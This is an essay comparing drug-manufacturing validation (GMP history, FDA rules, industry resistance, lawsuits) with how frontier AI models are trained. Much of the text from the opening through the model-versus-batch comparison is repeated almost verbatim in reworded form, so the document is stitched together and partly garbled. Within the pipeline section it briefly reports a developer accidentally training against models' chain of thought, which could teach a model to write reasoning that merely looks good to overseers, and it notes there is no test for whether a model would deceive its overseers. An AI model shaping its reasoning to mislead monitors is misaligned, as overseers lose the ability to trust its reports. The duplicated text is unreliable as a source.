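# Validated drug manufacturing and what it suggests for training frontier AI models

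## How a drug batch and an AI model are made

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally binding rules on how drug makers produce, record and check their products. Its central requirement is process validation, which means collecting evidence that a process, run as written, consistently yields a product that meets its specification. Regulators in the United States and Europe introduced these requirements over several decades of the twentieth century, often after accidents and despite considerable complaint from industry. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI now want similar practices from AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how closely training a model resembles making a drug.

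### Drug making before validation

Early drug companies relied on experienced staff and secret recipes. According to *2025 Pfizer Quality Week Lunch N Learn Notes* (2025), notes from a talk on the history of the American drug maker Upjohn, nobody in the nineteenth century tested ingredients or finished products, and labels carried no batch numbers. Later, an employee set up a small laboratory to check incoming materials. Both firms and the government gradually came to rely mainly on end-product testing, which means testing samples of the finished product.

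In December 1940, the Winthrop Chemical Company put on sale tablets of sulfathiazole, an antibacterial drug, that contained phenobarbital, a sedative. Hundreds of people died or were injured. *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) traces modern manufacturing standards to that incident. Congress had already required "adequate" manufacturing controls for new drugs in 1938 (Junod, 2004, *God, Motherhood and the Flag*). But until 1963, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could prove that a process had failed only by analysing the final product and finding it out of specification, according to *A Literature Review of Pharmaceutical Process Validation* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2003).

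### The terms, through one tablet

A hypothetical painkiller contains 100 milligrams of active ingredient per tablet. To make it, workers weigh out the active powder and the excipients (inactive ingredients such as fillers and lubricants), blend them, and press the blend into tablets. The tablets from one round of this process form a batch.

The specification lists the properties the product must have, with limits that a laboratory can check. A tablet's specification is short. The FDA's *Oral Solid Dosage Forms Pre/Post Approval Issues* (1994), a guide for its inspectors, names assay (the amount of active ingredient), content uniformity (whether each tablet holds about the same amount), hardness, friability (how easily the tablet crumbles) and dissolution (how fast the drug dissolves).

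The recipe goes into a master production record, which the firm must keep "to assure uniformity from batch to batch", according to *Master production and control records* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Each batch also gets its own batch record, a dated and signed account of how workers made it. The eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978) requires this account to identify the individual machines and the particular lot of every ingredient, give the weights and the yield, and name the people who performed and checked each significant step. If the master record calls for 20 kilograms of filler and the operator weighed out 20.1, the batch record must show 20.1.

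If the operator runs the blender for twenty-five minutes when the recipe calls for ten, that is a deviation, a departure from the written process. It may be harmless, but the FDA guide notes that lubricant blending time can alter how quickly a tablet releases its drug. The firm's quality control unit must review the records before it releases any batch, and the eCFR's *Production record review* requires the firm to investigate any unexplained discrepancy. If the investigators find that the blender has no automatic cut-off, fitting one would be a corrective action, a change made to prevent the deviation from recurring.

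A firm may also want to change the recipe itself, for example by using a cheaper lubricant. Change control requires the firm to assess and approve such a change before anyone on the factory floor acts on it. This matters because a new supplier's powder may have a different particle size, which could change how the tablets dissolve. The FDA's 1987 guideline on validation, quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Process Validation Evolution* (2017), called for firms to validate again whenever changes in formulation, equipment or process could affect the product.

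The recipe gets its authority from validation. The 1987 definition required documented evidence giving "a high degree of assurance" that the process will consistently produce what the specification describes. In 1994 the FDA told its inspectors to expect at least three full-size batches, made against limits the firm had fixed beforehand. A firm that sets its hardness limit while running the validation batches has proved little. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) extended validation to the product's whole life. A firm now gathers evidence while designing the process, while qualifying it for commercial production, and for as long as it makes the drug. Throughout, manufacturers should understand where variation comes from and control it in proportion to the risk.

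Testing the finished tablets is not enough on its own. Most tests destroy the tablet, so the firm can test only a few. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Blended powders also tend to separate during handling as larger or denser particles drift away from the rest, so a batch can be sound in one part and weak in another.

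### Approving a drug is not controlling a batch

Drug regulators do two different jobs that public debate often merges. They approve a drug if they judge from clinical trials that it is safe and effective enough to sell. They also enforce good manufacturing practice (GMP), which concerns whether the tablets in a given bottle match the ones patients took in the trial. The jobs are connected because the batch used in the pivotal trial is the reference for everything the factory makes later, but they are legally separate. The FDA says that a drug made in breach of GMP counts as "adulterated" even if there is nothing wrong with the drug itself.

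A manufacturer must still fix an approved process if it performs badly. The FDA guide describes a filed process that allowed a wide range of particle sizes, on the grounds that size made no difference to how the body absorbed the drug. A later GMP review found that particle size had a major effect on content uniformity, and the range had to be narrowed.

People who talk about an "FDA for AI" nearly always mean approval. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled one out in July 2026, rejecting formal licensing of the technology. A month earlier, an executive order had asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Licensing and pre-release assessment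 both concern whether a finished model should be released, while a requirement for validated training would concern how the developer made it.

### The training pipeline in order

A training pipeline is the data, code, hardware, settings and sequence of steps that turn raw data into a released model. A training run is one execution of all or part of it. Most developers publish little about either. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team released six models along with the training data, the code, 380 checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) and the logs of 58 training runs. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

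**Data selection.** The team assembled web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and added roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. (A token is a word or part of one.) At this step, a developer can record the sources, their proportions, and the programs that filtered them. Developers choose the proportions and can change them during training. The K2 team changed the flagship's mixture nearly halfway through, raising the share of web text and shifting weight from source code to worked reasoning about code.

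**Pre-training.** The model reads the data and learns to predict the next token, and a program adjusts the weights at each step to reduce the error, or "loss". The flagship's pre-training took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. The logs record the loss at every step, and the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps because hardware fails and the loss sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. The flagship needed 40 rollbacks, in which training resumed from an earlier checkpoint and the work done since that checkpoint was lost.

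*K2-Horizon* distinguishes automatic restarts, which the team treats as routine, from "interventions", which are deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. A tablet factory would treat an intervention as a deviation or a change needing approval, but in this training run engineers decided as they went. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and it recovered only after a rollback to an earlier one. The team had deliberately let its monitor keep restarting the run, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to judge how far to rewind. After pre-training, the team trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including much longer documents, in a stage developers call mid-training.

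The model then goes through **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers. The dataset is the main record of this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, lists 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets, screened against the benchmarks on which its developers later reported scores. Selecting or formatting the examples differently would produce a different model.

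In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. Some graders are simple programs. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran the model's code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passed every test. Other graders are trained models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers avoided these because noise in such a grader could dominate what the model learns. Open-ended writing has no answer key, however, so improving it generally requires human or machine judgement.

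The records from this step include the tasks, the graders and the transcripts of the attempts. Much can vary, sometimes for mundane reasons. For example, the Apertus developers dropped tool-use tasks from their production run because the servers hosting the tools could not keep up. Even the order of the stages varies. SFT followed by RL is common, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, repeated that sequence, doing each stage twice. The K2 team started with RL on its flagship, training a separate expert model in each of five domains. It then merged the experts' weights into a single model and finished with SFT.

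A consequential mistake in grading can also go unnoticed. Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer and that overseers read for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader sees that text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the developer Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in around 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and that nobody noticed for a long time.

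**Evaluation and release.** Developers test the model throughout the process and use the results to guide further training. When the K2 team tested its merged model, it found gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar software formats, and used the last round of SFT to address them. A failed test on a batch of tablets leads to an investigation and perhaps its rejection, whereas a disappointing evaluation often just leads to more training. Developers then release the model as a file of weights, which is 758 gigabytes for the K2 flagship.

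A training run leaves plenty of records, but often no single account of what people decided and why. In *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research proposes that developers document each intervention in a run together with the observation that prompted it. The essay acknowledges that developers already study their own runs, but mainly to debug capability and usability problems.

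### Where a model differs from a batch

A validated tablet process may make thousands of near-identical batches. Three trial batches are little extra work compared with that volume, and every later batch adds evidence about the process. A frontier pipeline makes one model, or a small family of them, before the developer changes the pipeline. The word "consistently" in the definition of process validation therefore applies to far fewer outputs, even if a training run could be repeated exactly.

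However, graders and code still carry over from one model to the next. The technical error behind the chain-of-thought exposure in Mythos Preview also affected Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, much as a faulty blender would spoil one batch after another.

A model is easier to test than a drug batch in one respect, because copies of its weights file are identical. Two tablets from one batch can differ, so a chemist who tests 100 of them has to infer the state of the rest. An evaluator who tests one copy of a model has tested every exact copy, but any fault the evaluator misses is also in all of them. Compressed builds are an exception because they store the weights less precisely, and the K2 team also released 23 of these.

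The difference I would expect to cause most trouble for a would-be AI regulator lies in the specification.

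## How a drug batch and an AI model are made

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally binding rules on how drug makers produce, record and check their products. Its central requirement is process validation, which means collecting evidence that a process, run as written, consistently yields a product that meets its specification. Regulators in the United States and Europe introduced these requirements over several decades of the twentieth century, often after accidents and despite considerable complaint from industry. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI now want something similar from the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how closely training a model resembles making a tablet.

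### Drug making before validation

Early drug companies relied on experienced staff and secret recipes. According to notes from a talk on the history of the American drug maker Upjohn, *2025 Pfizer Quality Week Lunch N Learn Notes* (2025), nobody in the nineteenth century tested ingredients or finished products, and labels carried no batch numbers. Later an employee set up a small laboratory to check incoming materials. Testing samples of the finished product (end-product testing) gradually became the main safeguard.

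In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company began selling tablets of the antibacterial drug sulfathiazole that contained phenobarbital, a sedative. Hundreds of people died or were injured, and *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) traces modern manufacturing standards to that incident. Congress had already required "adequate" manufacturing controls for new drugs in 1938 (Junod, 2004, *God, Motherhood and the Flag*). But until 1963, according to *A Literature Review of Pharmaceutical Process Validation* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2003), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could prove that a process had failed only by analysing the final product and finding it out of specification.

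### The terms, through one tablet

An imaginary painkiller has 100 milligrams of active ingredient in each tablet. To make it, workers weigh the active ingredient and the excipients (inactive ingredients such as fillers and lubricants), blend them, and press the blend into tablets. The tablets from one round of this process form a batch.

The specification is a written list of the properties the product must have, with limits that a laboratory can check. A tablet's specification is short. The FDA's 1994 guide for its inspectors, *Oral Solid Dosage Forms Pre/Post Approval Issues*, lists assay (how much active ingredient the tablet contains), content uniformity (whether each tablet contains about the same amount), hardness, friability (how easily the tablet crumbles) and dissolution (how fast the drug dissolves).

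The recipe goes into a master production record, which the firm must keep "to assure uniformity from batch to batch", according to *Master production and control records* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Each batch then gets its own batch record, a dated and signed account of how workers made it. The eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978) requires this account to identify the individual machines and the particular lot of every ingredient, give the weights and the yield, and name the people who performed and checked each significant step. The master record lists the ideal amount of an ingredient, while the completed batch record shows the amount actually used, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *frequently asked questions about batch records*.

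Suppose the operator runs the blender for twenty-five minutes instead of the ten in the recipe. This departure from the written process is called a deviation. It may be harmless, but the FDA guide notes that lubricant blending time can change how quickly a tablet releases its drug. The firm's quality control unit must review the records before it releases any batch, and the eCFR's *Production record review* requires the firm to investigate any unexplained discrepancy. If investigators find that the blender has no automatic cut-off, fitting one would be a corrective action, a change that stops the deviation from happening again.

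Suppose instead that the purchasing department finds a cheaper lubricant. This is a proposed change to the recipe rather than a departure from it. Change control requires the firm to assess the effect of such a change and approve it before anyone on the factory floor acts on it. This matters because a new supplier's powder may have a different particle size, which may make the tablets dissolve differently. The FDA's 1987 guideline on validation, quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Process Validation Evolution* (2017), called for firms to validate again whenever changes in formulation, equipment or process could affect the product.

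Validation is the reason to trust the recipe. The 1987 definition called for documented evidence giving "a high degree of assurance" that the process will consistently produce what the specification describes. In 1994 the FDA told its inspectors to expect at least three full-size batches, with limits fixed beforehand, since a firm proves little if it sets its hardness limit while running the validation batches. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) extended validation to the product's whole life, so a firm now gathers evidence while designing the process, while qualifying it for commercial production, and for as long as it makes the drug.

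The firm can't rely on testing alone, because testing uses up the tablets and so only a few can be tested. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Blended powders also tend to separate during handling, as larger or denser particles drift away from the rest, so a batch can be sound in one part and weak in another.

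### Approving a drug is not controlling a batch

Drug regulators do two different jobs that public debate tends to merge. They approve a drug when they judge from clinical trials that it is safe and effective enough to sell. They enforce GMP so that the tablets in a given bottle match the ones patients took in the trial. The jobs are connected because the batch from the pivotal trial is the reference for what the factory makes later, but they are separate in law. A drug made in breach of GMP is legally "adulterated", though the FDA explains that this does not necessarily mean anything is wrong with the drug.

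A firm must still fix an approved process that performs badly. The FDA guide describes an application that allowed a wide range of particle sizes because size did not affect how the body absorbed the drug. A later GMP review found that particle size had a major effect on content uniformity, and the firm had to narrow the range.

People who talk about an "FDA for AI" usually mean approval. In July 2026, Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled one out, rejecting formal licensing of the technology (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). A month earlier, an executive order had asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Licences and pre-release assessments both concern whether a finished model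 should be released, whereas a requirement for validated training would concern how the developer made it.

### The training pipeline in order

A training pipeline is the data, code, hardware, settings and sequence of steps that turn raw data into a released model. A training run is one execution of all or part of the pipeline. Developers rarely publish the full history of either. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. The team released six models along with the training data, code, logs of 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). The largest model has about 375 billion parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that training sets.

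Developers start by choosing data. The K2 team assembled web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and added roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text. At this step a developer can record the sources, the proportions chosen, and the programs that filtered the data. The proportions can change during training. Nearly halfway through training its flagship model, the K2 team raised the share of web text and replaced some of the source code with worked reasoning about code.

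In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, and a program adjusts the weights after each step to reduce the error, or "loss". For the flagship, this took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. The logs record the loss at every step, and the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps because hardware fails and the loss sometimes jumps. The team rolled the flagship back 40 times, each time resuming from an earlier checkpoint and discarding the work done since.

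*K2-Horizon* separates automatic restarts, which the team treats as routine, from "interventions", which are deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. In a tablet factory, an intervention would be either a deviation or a change needing approval, but here engineers decide as they go. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and got past the problem only after a rollback to an earlier checkpoint. The team had deliberately let the monitor keep restarting the run, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to judge how far to rewind. After pre-training, the team trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including much longer documents. Developers call this stage mid-training.

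Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. The dataset is the main record of this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, lists 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets. Its developers screened the samples against the benchmarks they later reported. Selecting or formatting the examples differently would produce a different model.

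In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. Some graders are simple programs. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran the model's code against test cases, and rewarded only fully correct results. Other graders are trained models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers avoided these because noise in such a grader could dominate what the model learns. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so improving it requires human or machine judgement.

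The records from this step include the tasks, the graders and the transcripts of the attempts. Much about the step can vary, sometimes for mundane reasons. The Apertus developers dropped tool-use tasks from their production run because the servers hosting the tools could not keep up. The order of the stages also varies. SFT followed by RL is common, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, ran that sequence twice. For its flagship, the K2 team did RL first, training a separate expert model in each of five domains, then merged the experts' weights into one model and finished with SFT.

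A small mistake in a grader can matter a great deal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader is given that text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the developer Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in around 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and that the error went unnoticed for a long time.

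Developers evaluate their models throughout the process and use the results to guide further training. When the K2 team tested its merged model, it found gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar software formats, and aimed the last round of SFT at them. If a batch of tablets fails a test, the manufacturer investigates and may reject the batch, whereas a disappointing evaluation often just leads to more training. The final release is a file of weights, which is 758 gigabytes for the K2 flagship.

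A training run leaves behind plenty of material, but an outsider would have a harder time finding out what people decided during the run and why. The essay *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers document each intervention in a run and the observation that prompted it. It acknowledges that developers study their own runs, but says they do so mainly to debug capability and usability problems.

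### Where a model differs from a batch

A validated tablet process may make thousands of near-identical batches. Three trial batches add little work compared with that volume, and every later batch adds evidence about the process. A frontier pipeline makes one model, or a small family of them, and the developer changes the pipeline before making the next. The word "consistently" in the definition of process validation therefore applies to far fewer products, even if a training run could be repeated exactly.

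Graders and code do, however, carry over from one model to the next. The technical error that caused the chain-of-thought exposure in Mythos Preview also affected two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, much as a faulty blender would spoil successive drug batches.

Copying makes the evaluator's job easier. Tablets from one batch can differ, so a chemist who tests 100 of them has to infer what the rest are like. Copies of a weights file are identical, so a test of one applies to all of them, but any fault the evaluator misses is also in every copy. The K2 team also released 23 compressed builds, which store the weights less precisely, so testing the original file doesn't fully cover them.

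The comparison is weakest on the specification. A tablet's specification fits on a page, and a laboratory can measure every line of it. AI developers also measure their models. The K2 flagship, for example, scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, one of the benchmarks its makers use to compare it with rivals. But nobody has settled what score would make a model unfit for release. A general-purpose model also receives requests that no list could cover in advance, and there is no agreed test for some of the properties people care about most, such as whether it would deceive its overseers when it expects to get away with it.

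People who look to drug making for guidance on AI might conclude that developers should have to validate their training processes, that the finished model should be judged regardless of how it was made, or that developers should choose their own methods. Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact: whether testing a finished product reveals a faulty process, whether anyone can repeat a training run, whether validation made drugs more reliable, whether records match what happened, and what the rules cost and whom they favoured.

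## How validation was imposed on drug makers, and how they resisted

In 1938, a US law required "adequate" controls in drug manufacturing. It took another 55 years for a court to rule, in 1993, that good manufacturing practice requires validation. Most steps along the way followed a failure, often a fatal one. Drug makers fought several of these steps, at first in written comments and later in court.

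### From "adequate" controls to the first GMP rules

In 1937 a manufacturer dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995). The law did not yet require manufacturers to test a medicine for toxicity before selling it. Congress changed that the following year with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which also required "adequate" controls for new drugs. Junod, the FDA's historian, notes that the agency wrote its first guide to what "adequate" meant only after the next disaster.

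The tablets in one lot of Winthrop's sulfathiazole contained, on average, no sulfathiazole and 350 milligrams of phenobarbital, when 100 to 150 milligrams is enough to put a person to sleep. The first warning came from Farmington, Missouri, but hundreds of federal inspectors did not set out to find the tablets until late March 1941. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained that Winthrop had not notified the agency immediately and had not satisfactorily explained why. By 2 April, 280,000 of about 386,000 tablets had been recovered, according to the American Medical Association. The death toll is still unsettled. US Deadly Events' *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*, a compilation of press reports and later histories, cites 17 deaths from newspapers that April and at least 82 from a later reference book, while the FDA's figure of nearly 300 combines deaths with injuries.

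The FDA needed no new law to respond. According to Swann, it demanded detailed production controls from Winthrop and every other sulfathiazole maker. The agency also added questions about manufacturing controls to the new drug application.

But an application only recorded what a firm promised to do. In the 1950s FDA inspectors had to find out whether firms kept their promises, and the agency judged inspectors largely by the bad products they caught. Arthur Beebe, an inspector at the time, recalled that anyone who came back from a two-week trip without a product seizure or two attracted suspicion. Makers of older drugs had made no such promises, because the 1938 requirement covered only new drugs.

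Congress acted on both problems in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal and 24 years after the first Act. Its amendments made any drug produced in breach of "current good manufacturing practice" legally adulterated. Lasker (1984), a federal judge, later recounted in *Nat. Ass'n of Pharmaceutical Mfrs. v. Dept. of Hlth* that one congressman told the House the main purpose was to hold makers of old drugs to the standards the law already set for new ones. The FDA issued its first GMP rules in 1963 and could now act without first finding a bad tablet.

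### Inspectors who stayed for months

*Problems In Obtaining And Enforcing Compliance With Good Manufacturing Practices For Drugs* (1973), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, describes those rules as the joint work of drug makers and the FDA, who began by reviewing the methods already in use. Many companies still had trouble complying, so in the late 1960s the FDA introduced the Intensified Drug Inspection Program.

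The idea came out of an office argument between Al Barnard, an FDA official, and a colleague who said the agency could regulate the industry only by certifying all drugs, as it already did with antibiotics. Barnard thought certification was no better than any other system at ensuring a perfect drug supply. He wanted inspectors to stay in a plant long enough to learn how it ran, and "whether or not the process was one that could be consistently repeated". This is close to what a firm now has to show in a validation study, and Barnard asked for it before FDA staff began talking about validation.

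Some of these inspections lasted nearly a year. One former official said the mission was to stay until a firm either complied or proved it couldn't, in which case the FDA would put it out of business.

The officials involved in the program later had mixed feelings about it. Gerald Vince, who coordinated it, thought it had been the right response to marginal firms that were operating as they had for the previous twenty years and ignoring basic controls. But he also thought the agency had overdone it. Inspectors spent too long in acceptable plants, looking for minor deviations or for problems that managers were already fixing, and the travel was expensive. Paul Hile, a former associate commissioner, saw a larger change in hindsight. The FDA had previously left firms to work out what the law required, and now it was "telling them how to run their business".

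Some complaints were about the inspectors. Richard Williams, who left the FDA in 1962 for the drug company Richardson-Merrell, found that many could not answer questions about the rules they were enforcing. Beebe, who worked at the agency, also complained of inspectors who insisted on their own reading of the rules and used no judgement.

The FDA told the GAO auditors that the program had brought "massive improvements" at the major prescription drug makers, and that it had ended because it consumed so many resources. But the auditors' own sample included five of these firms, and all five had critical deviations, the kind most likely to produce adulterated drugs, on successive inspections. The firms may still have improved a great deal between inspections, but the evidence for "massive" improvement is mainly the FDA's own statement.

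Ordinary inspections achieved less. In fiscal year 1971 the FDA made 7,124 inspections of drug producers. Nearly 4,000 were return visits to firms with earlier deviations, and on 2,174 of those visits inspectors found the firm still breaking the rules. Over two years the agency approved only 51 seizures, two injunctions and five prosecutions for GMP deviations. Inspectors visited one small maker of dental drugs three times in 32 months and counted 6 deviations, then 23, then 49, without recommending legal action. A cough-drop manufacturer with sales of about $30 million a year kept no batch records when inspectors came in 1968, and still had none in April 1970.

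The FDA's parent department objected that "critical" was misleading for some of these deviations, since inspectors had to judge each one in context, but it accepted the auditors' recommendations.

The most revealing case involved a firm with 26 deviations. The local FDA office recommended seizing two lots based on the inspection alone. The law allowed this because Congress had made a bad manufacturing process illegal in itself ten years earlier. Headquarters still refused, saying the deviations were not significant without a laboratory analysis of the product or other evidence of widespread defects.

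### The 1978 rule and the objections to it

In February 1976 the FDA proposed much more detailed GMP rules. It allowed 120 days for comments instead of the usual 60, and 168 respondents sent in about 2,000 pages. The agency published the final rule, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, with its answers to the comments in September 1978. The rule took effect in March 1979, just over three years after the proposal.

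Consumers strongly supported the proposal, especially expiry dates on medicines. Most manufacturers accepted many of the changes but objected to others. Some, particularly smaller firms, rejected the whole proposal, arguing that it would cost more than it was worth and would not improve drugs. The FDA replied that most manufacturers had raised their own standards since 1963, so the old rules no longer described current practice. It had considered quality, existing practice and cost when judging each comment, and had dropped or softened some provisions to avoid unjustified expense. It also redid its cost analysis with figures from commenters and concluded that the rule would have no major economic impact.

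A second group feared that rigid standards would hold back new technology, or that detailed rules would leave manufacturers and inspectors no room for sound judgement. The agency agreed that rules covering almost every kind of drug had to be general, and it loosened several passages. It also invited petitions from anyone who found a requirement too burdensome or knew a more efficient way to reach the same goal. But it left some detail in because firms kept writing to ask what the existing rules meant.

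Many commenters wanted the FDA to say "what" a manufacturer must achieve and leave the "how" to the firm. One suggested that instead of a signature, the rules should require any positive identification of the person who did a job, such as a number or initials. The FDA replied that its rules already left the "how" to firms, with few exceptions. A firm had to keep written records and procedures, for example, but could use any reasonable format. The agency said the exceptions were necessary where a lack of uniformity had caused trouble in the past, and that it had reconsidered each one and kept only those it could fully justify.

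The proposal required a second person to check certain work. Several people worried that such close supervision would discourage employees and make it hard to recruit good people for such dull duties. They suggested that checking with a different instrument would sometimes catch more errors than having a second person read the same one. The FDA was concerned enough about resentment to consider alternatives. It kept the second person because the checks covered tasks that depend on human judgement, where an undetected slip could lead to a wrong formulation or the release of a bad batch, and because existing rules required them. It encouraged firms to use a second instrument as well but decided that making this compulsory would cost too much.

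Firms also complained about having to write everything down, and most often cited a requirement for detailed cleaning procedures for "all" equipment. "It is not enough that employees 'know their jobs,'" the agency replied, because key people can be absent without warning, less experienced substitutes may have to step in, and new instructions have to reach whoever needs them. It did allow firms to write one procedure for a group of similar machines.

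The FDA also turned down requests to go further. One of its own employees wanted to make internal audits compulsory. The agency saw merit in the idea but thought nobody had yet defined or tested what a good audit programme should contain. Another commenter noted that firms often change their procedures and suggested keeping the old versions, which might help trace a problem that arose while they were in force. The agency already required this for master and batch production records, and let firms decide how to date and keep other documents.

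### Two lawsuits

Five months after the rules took effect, two trade associations sued. In *National Ass'n of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers v. Food & Drug Administration* (1980), they asked a federal court to declare that the rules were only "interpretive". A firm that ignored interpretive rules could still try to prove in court that its own methods were good manufacturing practice, whereas ignoring binding rules was automatically a violation. The associations lost, and lost again in 1981 on appeal to Judge Friendly's court, which also refused to rehear the case.

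By then the associations had begun a second suit, which attacked the content of the rules. They argued that "current" practice had to mean what manufacturers already generally did. The FDA said it could require a practice that few firms followed, as long as somebody in the industry had shown it to be feasible and valuable. Lasker sided with the agency because the associations' reading would have let manufacturers set the standard and would have tended to discourage improvement.

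The associations also complained that the rules were too vague because they specified what a firm must accomplish but not how. Many respondents had asked for this approach during the comment period. The government pointed out that the associations themselves had urged the FDA to use phrases such as "if necessary" and "appropriate criteria", the kind of wording they now called vague. Lasker noted that another court had upheld the phrase "current good manufacturing practice" against a similar challenge in 1968, and he found the more detailed rules easier to defend. The associations had lost on every count by May 1984, more than five years after the rule took effect.

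Firms had reason to fear both detailed and general rules, because a detailed rule limits how a manufacturer can work, while a general one leaves it unsure what an inspector will accept.

### Validation spreads from intravenous fluids to all drugs

In the early 1970s, contaminated intravenous fluids caused a series of bloodstream infections in American hospitals, and five patients died at a British hospital. Two officials in the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, Ted Byers and Bud Loftus, began urging manufacturers to prove that their sterilisation processes worked. Drug makers at first thought this "validation" applied only to large-volume fluids, but the FDA soon extended it to every injectable drug, and later to tablets and capsules.

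In June 1976 the FDA proposed a separate GMP rule for large-volume fluids. The draft set out formal requirements for validating and monitoring critical processes, according to BioPharm International's *Understanding Validation and Technical Transfer, Part I*. The FDA was still reviewing the comments two years later and eventually withdrew the proposal.

The general rule of 1978 gave validation a firmer legal basis, in an inconspicuous passage on sampling and testing. It required firms to set up controls that would "validate the performance" of processes likely to cause variation in the product. The FDA explained the requirement more clearly in its instructions to inspectors. *A Brief History Of Parenteral Process Validation* (Gorsky, 2020) quotes a 1978 inspection programme that defined a validated process as one "proved to do what it purports or is represented to do". Firms were to collect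 this proof from process development onwards, including through repeated production runs.

Industry and regulators spent much of the next decade discussing what this meant, including at seminars in Geneva in 1980 and Dublin in 1982. In 1980 Ed Fry of the FDA gave manufacturers a talk called "What We See That Makes Us Nervous". In 1984 Ken Chapman published a paper arguing that a firm's ability to validate commercial production depends on what it learned while developing the process.

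The FDA's guideline of May 1987, issued nine years after the rule, left out process design, which had been part of the idea of validation. In Gorsky's account, managers read the guideline's definition of validation as a demand for documents. They regarded validation as a "necessary evil", which meant making three batches in a row and writing them up. Deviations often occurred during these supposedly golden batches, but neither the firms nor the regulators saw them as signs of a flaw in the whole approach. Process design returned to the FDA's guidance only in 2011, as the first of three stages of validation.

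Some of the resistance came from production staff, who had practical reasons for it. *The History & Future of Validation* (Margetts and Lundsberg-Nielsen, 2021) describes long battles inside companies between regulatory staff, who wanted to register a process in as much detail as possible, and production staff, who preferred to stay vague. A production manager who committed to a narrow range might fail validation, or fail later in routine manufacturing. The company would also have to file paperwork with regulators for minor improvements. The rules therefore gave firms a reason to describe their processes loosely, although validation was meant to make them describe each process precisely and show that the process matched the description.

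Makers of bulk pharmaceutical chemicals, the ingredients that other firms turn into tablets and injections, resisted validation longest. They argued that their plants, equipment, cleaning methods and hygiene needs were too different for validation to suit them, and this remained the common view among them until the end of the 1980s. Kenneth Chapman later judged that most disputes over the basic concepts for non-sterile drugs had ended by 1988, and that the few remaining ones might help explain why some firms kept failing. Agreement on the concepts is compatible with grudging compliance, since a firm can accept a definition and still do as little as possible about it.

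### Barr Laboratories goes to court

No court had yet decided whether a firm had to validate its processes at all. The case that decided this involved Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker with plants in New York and New Jersey.

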